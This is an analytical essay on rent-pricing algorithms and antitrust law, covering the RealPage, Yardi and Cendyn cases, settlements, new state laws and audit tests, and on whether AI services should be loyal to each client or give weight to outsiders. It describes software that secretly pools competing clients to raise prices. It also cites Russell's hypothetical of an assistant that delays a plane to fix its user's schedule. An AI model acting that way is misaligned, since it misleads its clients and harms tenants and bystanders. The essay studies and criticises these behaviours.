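In a price-fixing case, competitors agree to subscribe to the same software, to follow its recommendations, or both. They may never speak to each other, so plaintiffs have to infer the agreement from each firm's separate dealings with the provider. Harrington writes that it would help plaintiffs if the provider had told each client that the software would produce prices above the competitive level, encouraged the client to charge them, and made clear that it was telling competitors the same thing. But clients pay a pricing company to discuss prices, so it is hard to tell legitimate advice from coordination.

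The terms of sale can be more revealing. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) gives the example of a provider that sells its software to a firm only if enough competitors also buy it. A firm that signs such a contract effectively accepts an invitation to collude. A fee that falls as more competitors subscribe could have the same effect less blatantly.

Plaintiffs also argue that no landlord would give confidential data to a company that serves its competitors unless it knew those competitors were doing the same. Tenants argued this in a 2023 suit against Yardi, another large supplier of rent-setting software. Harrington finds the argument unconvincing, because the software can be worth buying even if nobody else has it. In the earlier example of a city with weak and strong neighbourhoods, the only landlord to subscribe would earn 50 more per building, before the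 fee, just by no longer charging the same rent everywhere.

An information exchange is easier to prove, because clients' contracts set out what data they supply. The Justice Department alleged such an exchange in its case against RealPage and several landlords. Courts generally judge these exchanges under the rule of reason, because shared data can also help customers.

If the provider acts alone, there may be no agreement. Suppose each landlord signs up separately, believing that the software serves that landlord only, and the provider's citywide trials push rents to 50. The landlords have agreed only to buy software, not to raise rents. Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers companies that act alone, but only if they monopolize a market or try to, and the provider doesn't rent out apartments. The Federal Trade Commission can challenge unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement,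 but tenants cannot sue under that law themselves. The law would probably treat a general-purpose model the same way if it learned to give pooled advice because of how its developer measured results. Harrington and the law professor Samuel Weinstein address this kind of harm in a separate working paper, *A Remedy for Third-Party Pricing Algorithms* (2025).

### Hotels, apartments and travel agencies

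In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, people who had paid for hotel rooms in Las Vegas sued several hotels and Cendyn, the company that supplied the hotels' pricing software. A federal judge dismissed the case in May 2024. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another and argued that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, restrained trade. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument because the licences left each hotel free to set its own prices, and competitors do not restrain trade merely by independently buying the same software. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2026.

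The ruling makes sense for software that optimizes for each hotel separately. It is less persuasive for software that optimizes for all its clients together, because a hotel that follows such advice has stopped competing on price, whether or not a contract required it to. The court did not decide which kind of advice Cendyn's software gave.

Tenants have had more success. In December 2023, the federal judge in Tennessee overseeing their suits against RealPage let the main case proceed under the rule of reason. A year later, a federal judge in Seattle let the suit against Yardi proceed and held that the per se rule applied, so courts disagree about how to treat similar arrangements. Yardi then won a separate case in October 2025, when a California state court found that its software did not use clients' confidential data to set competitors' rents, a finding that leaves open the question of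 the software's objective.

European Union law also requires some form of collusion, but a client's knowledge may be enough. *Eturas* (2016), a Court of Justice case, concerned an online booking system that Lithuanian travel agencies shared. The system's administrator told the agencies in a message that it would cap discounts at 3%, then changed the software so that larger discounts took extra steps. The court held that authorities could presume an agency had colluded if it knew of the message and did not distance itself, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew of it. By this reasoning, landlords would be at risk if they kept using their software after learning that it pooled them, but not if they never found out.

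### The RealPage settlements

Under the settlement the Justice Department announced in November 2025, RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets separate limits on the data the software uses to calculate rents and the data RealPage uses to train it.

When RealPage's software calculates a rent, it generally may not use nonpublic data from other owners' buildings. RealPage may train models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. It may use other owners' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after the landlord has approved an offer. Three models, including that one, may estimate differences between states but not between smaller areas. Any other model trained on nonpublic data must treat the whole country alike. RealPage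 also may not base rent recommendations on nonpublic data from its calls to landlords.

The judgment also changes several features of the software. Landlords must choose their own limits for automatic acceptance, and any cap on rent changes must be the same for increases and decreases. Landlords must be able to let the software go as far below the market range as above it. RealPage may not reward clients for accepting recommendations or make it harder to reject them.

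Another rule stops the software from lowering a building's target number of leases, except to round it. This rule comes closest to regulating the objective, because pooled advice raises rents by leaving more homes empty. But the software could still recommend pooled rents without changing the target if it underestimated how many tenants a higher rent drives away. None of the terms specifies whose profit the software should maximize.

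A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, which can be extended by 18 months. The monitor can inspect the code and the documents that show how RealPage trains its models, but its reports go to the government and normally stay confidential. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. During the first five years, the government can ask the court for further measures if the judgment has not fully remedied the alleged violations.

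The court probably entered the RealPage judgment in mid-May 2026, but reports conflict on when it became final. *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 2026), published on May 18, reports final approval in its headline but preliminary approval in its summary. The next day, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported that the judge had signed off. A July 6 filing (Department of Justice, 2026) calls the judgment "entered", so the court had entered it by then.

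The federal settlement did not end the states' claims. The North Carolina attorney general's office told WSOC-TV that its case was continuing. In September, a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal had made their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

Tenants also sued many of the landlords, whose settlements total $359,925,000. Strupp (2026) reported on November 3, in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, that the court had approved them, citing an October 15 filing. The money is for people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. These renters have until January 29, 2027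 to file a claim. The landlords deny wrongdoing.

The fund covers seven years but is less than a third of the $1.26 billion that Calder-Wang and Kim's figures imply for 2023 alone. That estimate is rough, but it suggests the payments fall well short of what pooling cost tenants. The settlements also limit what states can recover. In July 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and court orders but not bring claims on behalf of residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

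### New laws in New York and California

In October 2025, New York and California both passed laws that make cases against shared pricing software easier to bring. New York's S7882 covers rental housing software that collects rents, lease terms or similar data from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or occupancy levels. If a landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents using such recommendations, the law treats that as an agreement not to compete, so nobody has to prove that landlords communicated. The software's providers can be liable too. RealPage sued the following month, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech.

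The New York law comes closer than the Sherman Act to covering a provider that acts alone. But it defines the software by the data it collects rather than by what it maximizes. Advice designed to benefit only the landlord who receives it could therefore break the law if it draws on other landlords' rents, even where it would lower rents.

California's AB 325 covers all industries and took effect in January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. Using or distributing such an algorithm is illegal if it is part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price. Plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the firms, which should help more of them reach the stage where they can demand code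 and records. A provider that optimizes for its clients together without an agreement or coercion would still not break this law.

### Does limiting data change the objective?

The Justice Department's settlement and New York's law both focus on data. The earlier example of a city with weak and strong neighbourhoods shows how much limits on data alone could achieve. Suppose every landlord subscribes, and a strict limit stops the software from telling the two kinds of neighbourhood apart. The table shows the rents the software would recommend and the tenants' average surplus per building.

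| Objective | Rents with full data | Tenants' surplus | Rent with limited data | Tenants' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-client | 26.7 and 40 | 2,311 | 33.3 | 2,422 |
| Pooled | 40 and 60 | 1,300 | 50 | 1,450 |

If the advice is still optimized for all clients together, limiting the data makes tenants 150 better off per building, but the average rent is still 50. Keeping the data but optimizing the advice for each client alone makes them 1,011 better off.

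Worse data might also weaken a pool indirectly, because clients with less useful software will leave at a lower markup. But this assumes clients know they could earn more by leaving and undercutting the pool. If they think they are already getting advice optimized for them alone, they have no reason to consider doing so.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, argues that RealPage could still coordinate rents without any nonpublic data. For example, it could recommend an arbitrary 20% increase to every client in a market. Each landlord, expecting competitors to get similar advice, could then "safely adopt a 10% increase". On the two-landlord street, that would raise rents from 33.3 to 36.7 and each landlord's profit by 100. "Safely" is a little strong, since either landlord could earn another 12.5 by cutting its own rent to 34.2. But that gain is small,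 and landlords who trusted the software might not notice it.

The institute also objects that landlords can still enter data they have collected about competitors. It says RealPage may use these data to calculate rents and to train models, but the proposed judgment forbids training on them. The objection about calculating rents is stronger, especially where a few landlords regularly exchange information. LRO's users mostly entered competitors' data themselves, and Calder-Wang and Kim's conduct test still favoured joint profit maximization among them.

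Even training on the year-old data that RealPage is allowed to use could produce pooled advice. If rents across a state rose together last year, a renewal model trained on that year's leases would underestimate how many tenants a landlord would lose by being the only one to raise rents.

Limits on data may also hurt tenants. As the institute acknowledges, software without recent local data will probably be worse at predicting when demand is about to fall, and in the 2009 recession rents fell faster in buildings that used the software than in other buildings. In the model in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, sharing occupancy data makes landlords compete harder, so a ban on sharing would raise rents. If that model is right, the judgment could take away a benefit of the software without changing its objective.

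According to *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026), the government told the court that the settlement fully resolves the problem, and it did not change its mind after receiving eight public comments. The law firm Taft, writing for landlords, is as doubtful as the institute that much will change. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, Taft calls the case "much ado about nothing" and expects landlords to carry on "mostly with business as usual".

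### A test based on who subscribes

Harrington's 2024 paper proposes using prices to detect an agreement. If competitors agree to subscribe together, each compares its profit in the group with its profit if nobody subscribed, so the provider can charge them the most by maximizing their joint profit. As the group grows, it faces fewer outside competitors, so its prices rise. If each firm decides alone, the provider has no reason to add a markup on average, as in the earlier model of a fixed fee.

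Harrington derives formulas for both cases, which give these average rents for the city of many landlords.

| Share of landlords who subscribe | Clients' rent if they agreed to subscribe | Non-clients' rent in that case | Everyone's rent if each landlord decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35.8 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 39.0 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| 75% | 43.5 | 35.4 | 33.3 |
| 100% | 50 | – | 33.3 |

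The gap between rents in weak and strong neighbourhoods grows equally in both cases, so only the average is informative. The test needs only prices and the share of firms that subscribe, which plaintiffs may be able to find before they can see the code. Harrington thinks such evidence could be enough to stop a court from dismissing a case at the start.

Users of YieldStar and LRO charged higher rents as each product's local share grew. This pattern fits the agreement column, but unmeasured costs could also explain it.

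Harrington also predicts that clients who have agreed to subscribe will charge more than non-clients, but this prediction is less useful here. Harrington assumes that landlords without the software charge the most profitable single rent, while Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that these landlords' markups were well below the most profitable level. Landlords using good software that optimizes for each client separately would therefore also charge more than landlords without it.

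Even a clear positive result would be better evidence of a pooled objective than of an agreement, because citywide trials could lead a provider to recommend the same rents whether landlords had agreed or subscribed independently. The test also assumes that a provider knows what it is maximizing and chooses its objective to earn the highest fee. Neither is true of a provider that pools its clients by accident.

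The test can also miss harm, because a provider that adds no markup on average can still cost tenants money by making rents respond more strongly to demand.

### Auditing the software

Auditors with access to the software can change one input at a time and see how its recommendations respond. Harrington suggests varying the share of firms that subscribe. In the city example, suppose an auditor raises that share from half the landlords to all of them. Software designed for landlords who subscribed independently would lower its recommended rent from 26.7 to 23.3 in weak neighbourhoods and raise it from 40 to 43.3 in strong ones. Software designed for a group that agreed to subscribe would raise both rents, from 32.4 to 40 and from 45.7 to 60.

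This works only if the software takes the number of subscribers into account. If pooling comes from a mistaken estimate of demand, changing the client list may have no effect. The auditor would then have to check the estimate, for example by raising the rent in one building while its neighbours' rents stay the same. If the software predicts that one tenant will leave but two do, it is underestimating the loss and recommending rents that are too high for that client. The result from a single building would be noisy, so an audit would need many trials.

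RealPage's monitor will have access to much of what such an audit needs. But the monitor's job is to check compliance with the judgment, which does not require RealPage to optimize its advice for each client alone. If the monitor found that RealPage's demand estimates produced rents that were optimized for all its clients together, the monitor could still report that the company had followed every rule about data.

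### Separate models and smaller providers

Another remedy is to require a separate model for each competing client. The closest example is a proposed judgment against Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 American apartments for their owners. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the judgment would bar Willow Bridge's own pricing software from combining data from different owners, even though all of them are its clients. Software it bought from another company could not combine owners' data either, or use an algorithm trained on data from outside Willow Bridge. Willow Bridge also could not agree with a competitor to use the same product.

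Using a separate model for each landlord would stop the software from calculating one landlord's rent with another's private records. It would not guarantee that each landlord got advice based only on its own interests. A model trained only on one landlord's history could still underestimate how many tenants a higher rent drives away, and a provider could build that mistake into every model. Each model would also have less data to learn from, which would hurt small landlords most.

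Limiting a provider's market share would instead reduce what it could gain from pooling. If one provider pooled all the landlords in the city, the average rent would be 50. If three providers each pooled a different third of them, it would be 37.5. Such a limit would remove three quarters of the markup without anyone having to inspect an algorithm, though the providers might later learn not to undercut one another.

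The right limit is hard to determine. Eschenbaum's 30% threshold for batteries may just be the point at which pooling becomes large enough to measure. A limit would also have to apply to local markets. RealPage's national share of about a fifth would fall within a 30% limit, but in Belltown, firms that used its software in at least some of their buildings ran most of the apartments.

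## Should an AI service be loyal to each client separately?

None of the American laws and settlements on pricing software specifies whose profit a provider should maximize. The simplest answer is an own-client objective, which means maximizing each client's profit separately. This would protect tenants as well as clients, because competition between landlords keeps rents down, at least as long as the software hasn't learned to predict retaliation for a price cut. The provider wouldn't need any information about the tenants to do this.

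### What a provider owes its clients

In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimize conflicts of interest, make any remaining ones visible and put the user's interests first. They were mainly worried about assistants such as Alexa, which might steer a shopper towards products that profit the company behind them. Pooling clients' interests creates a conflict between clients, and can do so even if the company takes nothing extra for itself.

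Aguirre and colleagues also argue for loyalty on practical grounds. They expect users who trust an assistant to share more with it, which should improve its advice. People tell a doctor or lawyer things they wouldn't tell a salesperson, because they expect the doctor or lawyer to put them first. A landlord who learned that the software was also optimizing for the neighbour's profit would have good reason to withhold information and override its recommendations.

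Aguirre and colleagues also suggest that AI could be more loyal than a human professional, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. But even if the software has no interests of its own, a provider that takes a share of its clients' revenue has a reason to optimize for them together.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) derives a stricter standard from the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must act in someone else's interest. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from has broken her duty even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiaries cannot rely on her judgement when she has a stake in the outcome. By this standard, a provider could wrong its clients by optimizing for them together, even when they all gain. The two landlords on the street would each earn 2,500 instead of 2,222, but neither would get the independent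 advice they paid for.

Lange's argument is about assistants that people come to rely on over weeks or months, and Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work. Applying the argument to landlords who buy pricing software extends it beyond the cases Lange considers. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), current law does not extend fiduciary duty even to conversational AI.

### A representative or a tool

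What loyalty requires also depends on what the client is buying. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes between proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools. A proxy represents its user and decides as the user would. A tool is a means to a good result, and its developer decides how it should pursue that result.

They give the example of two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a popular restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The popular restaurant takes no bookings, and each diner has a 50% chance of getting in. The mediocre one will certainly have a table. Nate takes the chance and Kate doesn't. A proxy for Kate would book the mediocre restaurant. A tool that maximized expected value would send her to the popular one, because a 50% chance of a dinner worth more than twice as much has a higher expected value.

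A proxy for a landlord who cares only about profit would have to use an own-client objective, because that landlord would not give up money for a neighbour. The tool model is less demanding. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare tools to retirement funds, which savers choose from a short menu after seeing each fund's past returns and losses. Pooled software would look excellent on such a menu. But one saver's return hardly depends on which funds other savers choose, while a pooled landlord's whole gain comes from the neighbours' higher rents. A landlord therefore can't tell from good past results whose profit the software was maximizing.

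### Advisers whose clients compete

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) summarizes the duties that American law imposes on anyone acting as another person's agent. An agent may not support the other side in a transaction, assist the client's competitors or use the client's confidential information for someone else. Read literally, the rule about competitors would stop one company from setting rents for two landlords on the same street. Human professionals often manage conflicts like this by disclosing them, getting the clients' consent, assigning separate advisers or refusing the work.

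Disclosure works badly for ordinary users. Aguirre and colleagues point out that companies tend to bury notices in terms of use that nobody reads, and that people dismiss the ones that are hard to miss, such as privacy pop-ups. Landlords are more likely to read a contract, but in an honest notice the provider would have to admit that a landlord could earn more by undercutting the pool. The notice could also serve as evidence of a price-fixing agreement in American courts and, under the *Eturas* ruling, of collusion in Europe.

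Kolt writes that getting informed consent from everyone who shares a popular AI agent, possibly thousands or millions of people, would be "highly impractical if not impossible". A provider that sets rents would need consent from fewer clients, because only nearby competitors matter. It could ask the ten management firms in Belltown, but if they agreed to let it maximize their joint profit, they would be fixing prices. Landlords who agree to pooled rents do so at their tenants' expense, whereas clients who agree to share a lawyer mainly risk their own interests.

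Keeping clients separate carries over better to AI services. A consultant can't forget what another client said, but a provider can run a separate copy of a model for each client and give it only that client's records. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents on opposite sides of a sale seem to have bargained for their own sides. But separate copies can still share a pooled objective. Lange recommends that companies separate the staff responsible for keeping users engaged from those who decide how an assistant behaves. A pricing company could similarly keep anyone responsible for clients' total revenue from deciding what the software learns to maximize.

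A provider's last resort is to refuse clients. According to Lange, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if possible, prevent it from influencing the advice if not, and stop the activity if neither can be done. A provider could eliminate the conflict by accepting only one landlord in each neighbourhood, since it would then have no competing clients there to optimize for together. But the firms in Belltown would then need ten providers, and the largest firm would probably get the best one. Refusing clients is even less practical for general-purpose models, because only a few companies make the leading ones and most businesses have more competitors than that.

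### When everyone's assistant is loyal

Even perfect loyalty to each client can leave all of them worse off. Hughes, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, discuss collective action problems, in which the group does best if everyone cooperates but each person can gain by not cooperating. One example is a neighbourhood fireworks show that people can watch from the street without paying. An assistant that considered only its user's interests would advise against buying a ticket, and if everyone followed that advice, there would be no money for a show. Hughes and colleagues worry that assistants will make people better at pursuing their own interests without the social norms and concern for reputation that usually restrain them.

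Traffic makes the loss easy to calculate. Take the two roads from the earlier traffic example, and call the one that always takes 1 hour the ring road and the other, which takes x hours when a fraction x of drivers use it, the shortcut. A loyal navigation service sends everyone down the shortcut, which is never slower, so everyone spends an hour on it. For any split, the average journey takes

(1 − x) × 1 + x × x

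hours. As Georgia Tech lecture notes on this example show, the average is lowest when half the drivers take each road. The ring road still takes an hour, the shortcut takes half an hour, and the average is 0.75 hours.

The even split makes nobody worse off, because the drivers on the ring road would have spent an hour travelling anyway. But each of them could save almost 30 minutes by switching to the shortcut, and a loyal service would tell them so, ignoring the delay that each extra car causes to everyone already on that road. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that standard models of self-interested routing assume a driver will switch roads to save a minute even if this delays other people by an hour in total.

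If every driver is a client, the share who take the shortcut settles at x = 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight the service gives to other clients' travel time.

| λ | Drivers on the shortcut | Time on the shortcut | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 0.5 | 67% | 40 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 1 | 50% | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |

A service could make the even split fair by sending each driver along the ring road every other day. Each driver would then average 45 minutes, so all of them would have a reason to agree in advance, though each would be tempted to cheat on ring-road days.

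The lecture notes cite a theorem by Roughgarden and Tardos that limits the loss from loyal routing in simple cases. If each road's travel time rises linearly with its traffic, self-interested routing takes at most a third longer, on average, than the best possible routing. Real roads slow down much more sharply as they fill up, so the loss can be larger.

### Navigation apps and residential streets

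*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which routing drivers closer to the best overall pattern cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30% and shortened individual journeys by one to three minutes. Google Research tested a mild version on real drivers, alternating for six months between its normal routing and a version that steered trips away from selected congested stretches. The alternative routes had similar travel times, so the diverted drivers gave up little. The recommended route changed for fewer than 2% of trips, and speeds on the targeted stretches rose by around 2%.

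These results cover only drivers and leave out the people who live beside the roads. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) models the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles and two parallel local roads. When nobody uses a routing app, most drivers stay on the freeway and the local roads remain fast. As more drivers use apps, traffic moves onto the local roads until every route takes the same time.

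Whether pooled routing would help residents depends on where they live. In the two-road example, loyal routing sends all the traffic down the shortcut, while pooled routing splits it evenly between the shortcut and the ring road. Pooling therefore halves the traffic for people living on the shortcut but brings traffic to people living on the ring road, who would otherwise have none. A busy residential street is usually more like the shortcut, because drivers use it only when it saves them time.

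Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic jam by GPS*, analysed 90 news stories, mostly from Britain and the United States, about harm from navigation apps. Congestion was a main concern in 34 of them, heavy lorries on unsuitable roads in 21, safety risks in 14 and accidents in 9. A student in New Jersey was late for class because traffic on a street that apps recommended as a shortcut had blocked in the student's parked car. The stories show that such harm happens, but not how common it is, because the researchers searched specifically for reports of it.

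*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2026) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome and found that navigation services moved drivers towards major roads instead. The simulation used real route recommendations and assumed that each service optimizes for the individual driver. In Florence, highways and other major roads produced about 18% of traffic's carbon dioxide emissions when nobody used a navigation service and 36% when everybody did. In heavy traffic in Rome, four of the six services reduced emissions when few drivers used them but raised emissions by up to 9% when most did. Even a service that tried to save fuel on each trip showed a similar pattern, since fuel-saving routes can become congested too.

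Cornacchia and colleagues used typical traffic conditions instead of live ones, so their simulation leaves out detours around accidents and roadworks. Apps may therefore favour main roads on a normal day but flood side streets when a main road is blocked. Detours can also help residents. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulated the village of Schattdorf and found that rerouting reduced residents' exposure to nitrogen dioxide. That result comes from a single run, in a village where traffic can spread across several parallel streets.

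### People without an assistant

Loyal assistants can also push people who don't have one out of a queue. Hughes and colleagues point to software that buys large numbers of tickets for resale, at other buyers' expense. An assistant that buys only for its user could have a similar effect. Suppose 400 people want 100 tickets at a fixed price and are equally quick to order, so each has a 25% chance of getting one. If 200 of them get assistants that always order first, their chances rise to 50% and everyone else's fall to zero. If the other 200 then get assistants, everyone is back at 25% but has an assistant to pay for. The same could happen when a landlord lets a flat to the first suitable applicant.

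Pooling would not help people without assistants, because a provider trying to get its clients as many tickets as possible would also order first. The seller could solve this by holding a lottery among everyone who applied within a day.

There may also be subtler disadvantages. Hughes and colleagues suggest that if assistants can easily arrange meetings with one another, people who have an assistant may start to favour others who have one.

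### Can loyalty include other people?

Aguirre and colleagues discuss an objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Russell's example, a user has accidentally promised the same evening to his wife, for their twentieth anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general. His loyal assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's values, including his concern for other people, and would have some hard ethical limits.

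The reply works best when the user is a person who can see the harm. Few people would delay a plane full of passengers to fix a mistake in their diary. But a driver may not know that a shortcut passes a school, which is why Schade and colleagues propose that apps show how a route affects residential areas. A company that buys pricing software to increase its profit may have no concern for tenants, so software that reflects the company's wishes would not protect them. Aguirre and colleagues would also require assistants to give other people some minimum weight, but that already moves from loyalty towards a social objective.

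*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes training AI agents to be loyal to the client except when that would mean breaking the law. Outsiders would then depend on lawmakers for protection, and that may be enough for residents of busy streets. Local governments have closed streets, banned turns and lowered speed limits, and Schade and colleagues report that most of these measures succeeded, though their evidence comes from news stories. A navigation service that obeys a turn ban can still find each driver the quickest legal route.

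Hughes and colleagues agree that laws can solve some collective action problems, provided that penalties stop any provider from attracting users by breaking the rules for them. But they doubt anyone could write rules in advance that covered every such problem.

Kolt rejects "single-minded loyalty" as the goal for AI agents. An agent running an online shop for one owner might discriminate unfairly on price or buy products that damage the environment. Kolt adds that the law already lets agents serve several people with different interests, and can require a trustee to treat several beneficiaries impartially. Kolt concludes that AI agents should promote a wider range of interests and values, but leaves open whose interests.

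Kolt is right that loyalty to one client can harm third parties, but the comparison with trustees doesn't show how to protect them. A trustee must be impartial between beneficiaries, and a provider's beneficiaries are its clients. A provider that valued every landlord's profit equally would be impartial, and it would recommend a rent of 50. It would be less single-mindedly loyal than a provider giving own-client advice, yet the tenants would be worse off. Kolt's argument therefore supports counting outsiders' interests, but not pooling clients.

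### Where separate loyalty is enough

Loyalty to each client separately protects outsiders best when clients compete to sell to them, buy from them or employ them. A provider that advises landlords, battery owners, advertisers or hospitals should therefore optimize for each client separately unless it can show that outsiders would gain from a different objective. This will not prevent every harm, since a model shared by many employers can still reject the same job applicant at all of them.

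Being loyal to each client separately protects outsiders less well when clients compete for something they can use up or clog, such as tickets or road space. It is reasonable for drivers to agree to take turns on the slower road, as long as this doesn't just move the traffic to someone else's street.

The same client may need both kinds of advice. A property company could use one assistant to set rents and route maintenance vans. The assistant should set the rents for that company alone, but it could coordinate the vans with other clients' vehicles to reduce congestion. Neither objective would include the interests of the people who live along the route, so they would still depend on traffic rules or on a service that gave those interests some weight.

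## Should the objective give weight to outsiders?

Own-client advice protects tenants only indirectly, by keeping their landlords in competition. A service could protect outsiders directly by counting the harm its advice does to them. This is the idea behind social alignment, which Korinek and Balwit contrast with direct alignment to the operator's own goals. They would count even effects that run through prices, such as lower wages when AI displaces workers. Higher rent is another such effect.

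### Pooling can fail both the client and the outsider

Korinek and Balwit point out that an AI system can be aligned with a group, such as a company or a city, and still impose costs on people outside it. Pooled rent software is an example, with the provider's clients as the group. On the two-landlord street, the software is misaligned with the tenants, who pay more than they would under own-client advice. It is also misaligned with each landlord it advises, because either one could earn more by undercutting the pooled rent of 50.

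*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* treats alignment as a relationship among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. A system is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense. When a provider pools its clients to increase its commission, the system favours the developer over the user, and the higher rents harm society. But the scheme treats the user as a single party, so it needs a further distinction when users compete, because advice can then benefit users as a group while harming the user who asked for it.

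Software can be socially aligned without counting everybody's interests. Korinek and Balwit give the example of two corporations whose AI systems compete for market share. Each gains at the other's expense, but society accepts this as long as the competition is lawful and benefits consumers. By the same reasoning, rent software that optimizes for each landlord separately can be socially aligned even though it leaves tenants out of its calculations. Adding an explicit weight on outsiders is worthwhile only if it leaves them better off than competition alone does.

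### How much weight?

Suppose the software maximizes the two landlords' combined profit plus ω (omega) times the tenants' surplus. If both rents rise slightly from p, the landlords' combined profit changes by 2(100 − 2p) per unit of the increase. The tenants lose one unit of money for every home they rent, or 2(100 − p) in total. The software raises rents until the landlords' gain equals ω times the tenants' loss, which gives

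p = 100(1 − ω)/(2 − ω)

The last column of the table shows what a landlord would earn by leaving the service and choosing the most profitable rent while the neighbour kept following the advice.

| ω | Rent | Profit per landlord | Tenants' surplus | Profit of a landlord who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,813 |
| 0.25 | 42.9 | 2,449 | 3,265 | 2,551 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 4,444 | 2,222 |
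| 0.75 | 20 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 1,250 |

A weight of one half on tenants' interests gives the competitive rent. With any smaller weight, tenants pay more than they would if the software served each landlord separately and ignored tenants. A provider could truthfully advertise that it considers tenants' interests and still raise their rent, because a weight of 0.25 undoes less than half of the increase that pooling causes.

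To help tenants, a provider would do better to stop pooling first and then give weight to the tenants' surplus. If the software gives weight λ to the neighbour's profit and ω to the tenants' surplus, the rent is 100(1 − ω)/(3 − λ − ω). With ω at 0.25, the rent is 42.9 under full pooling (λ = 1) and 27.3 without pooling (λ = 0).

The one-half figure is specific to this street, where half the tenants who leave one building move next door. If the buildings are alike, the weight that cancels out pooling equals the share of departing tenants who move to another client's building. On the second street in the conduct-test example, where a quarter of them move next door, the weight is 0.25. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that at most 21% of tenants who leave a building over its rent move to another building in their data, so a weight of about 0.2 might be enough in real rental markets.

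On the toll road with two owners, own-client advice is worse for outsiders than pooling. It produces a total toll of 66.7, which a pooled service would choose only if it gave the drivers' surplus a weight (ω) of −1. Competition doesn't protect the drivers, so counting their interests achieves much more. A pooled service with ω at 0.5 would lower the total toll to 33.3.

### Would clients stay?

If the objective gives tenants and landlords equal weight, landlords make no profit and so have no reason to subscribe. The rent in the example is zero because tenants cost the landlord nothing. If each tenant cost the landlord 20, the rent would be 20 and the landlord would still make no profit. In the table, a landlord gains nothing by leaving only when the weight on tenants is one half. At smaller weights, a landlord gains by leaving and undercutting the neighbour, and at larger weights by leaving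 and charging more.

If its forecasts are useful, the provider can give outsiders some weight without losing clients. In the city where only the software can tell weak neighbourhoods from strong ones, a provider that gave the software away but required clients to follow its advice could raise ω to about 0.66 before a landlord would do better to leave. Rents would average 25.2 instead of 33.3. Compared with own-client advice, tenants would be about 600 better off per building and landlords about 350 worse off. Good forecasts also keep clients from leaving in Harrington's model of joint profit maximization, but there clients would leave to undercut the pool, while here they would leave to charge more.

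However, the provider would earn nothing at that weight, and a competitor with equally good software that optimized only for its own clients could take all of the provider's clients. A law imposing the same weight on every provider would prevent this, though landlords could still go back to setting rents by hand.

Some clients might choose to give weight to outsiders. A housing charity may want low rents for its tenants, and software that followed the charity's wishes would be both directly and socially aligned. But this would not help the tenants of landlords who care only about profit.

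### Who chooses the weight?

Korinek and Balwit discuss social welfare functions, formulas that score an outcome by how it affects everybody. If the formula adds up money regardless of who has it, ω is 1. If an extra dollar matters more to tenants than to landlords, ω should be above 1, and the software would recommend rents below cost. A formula that counts only the worst-off person would probably also favour tenants, up to the point where landlords stopped offering homes. Choosing a formula means taking a position on how to distribute income, and people disagree about that.

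Korinek and Balwit also cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no general method can combine individuals' preferences into a complete and rational ranking for society unless one person dictates the ranking. They propose aligning AI only with the comparisons on which people broadly agree. For example, most people might agree that software should not secretly pool competing landlords and raise the rent from 33.3 to 50, even if they disagree about whether 20 would be better than 33.3. A provider could then rule out pooled rents without choosing a value of ω.

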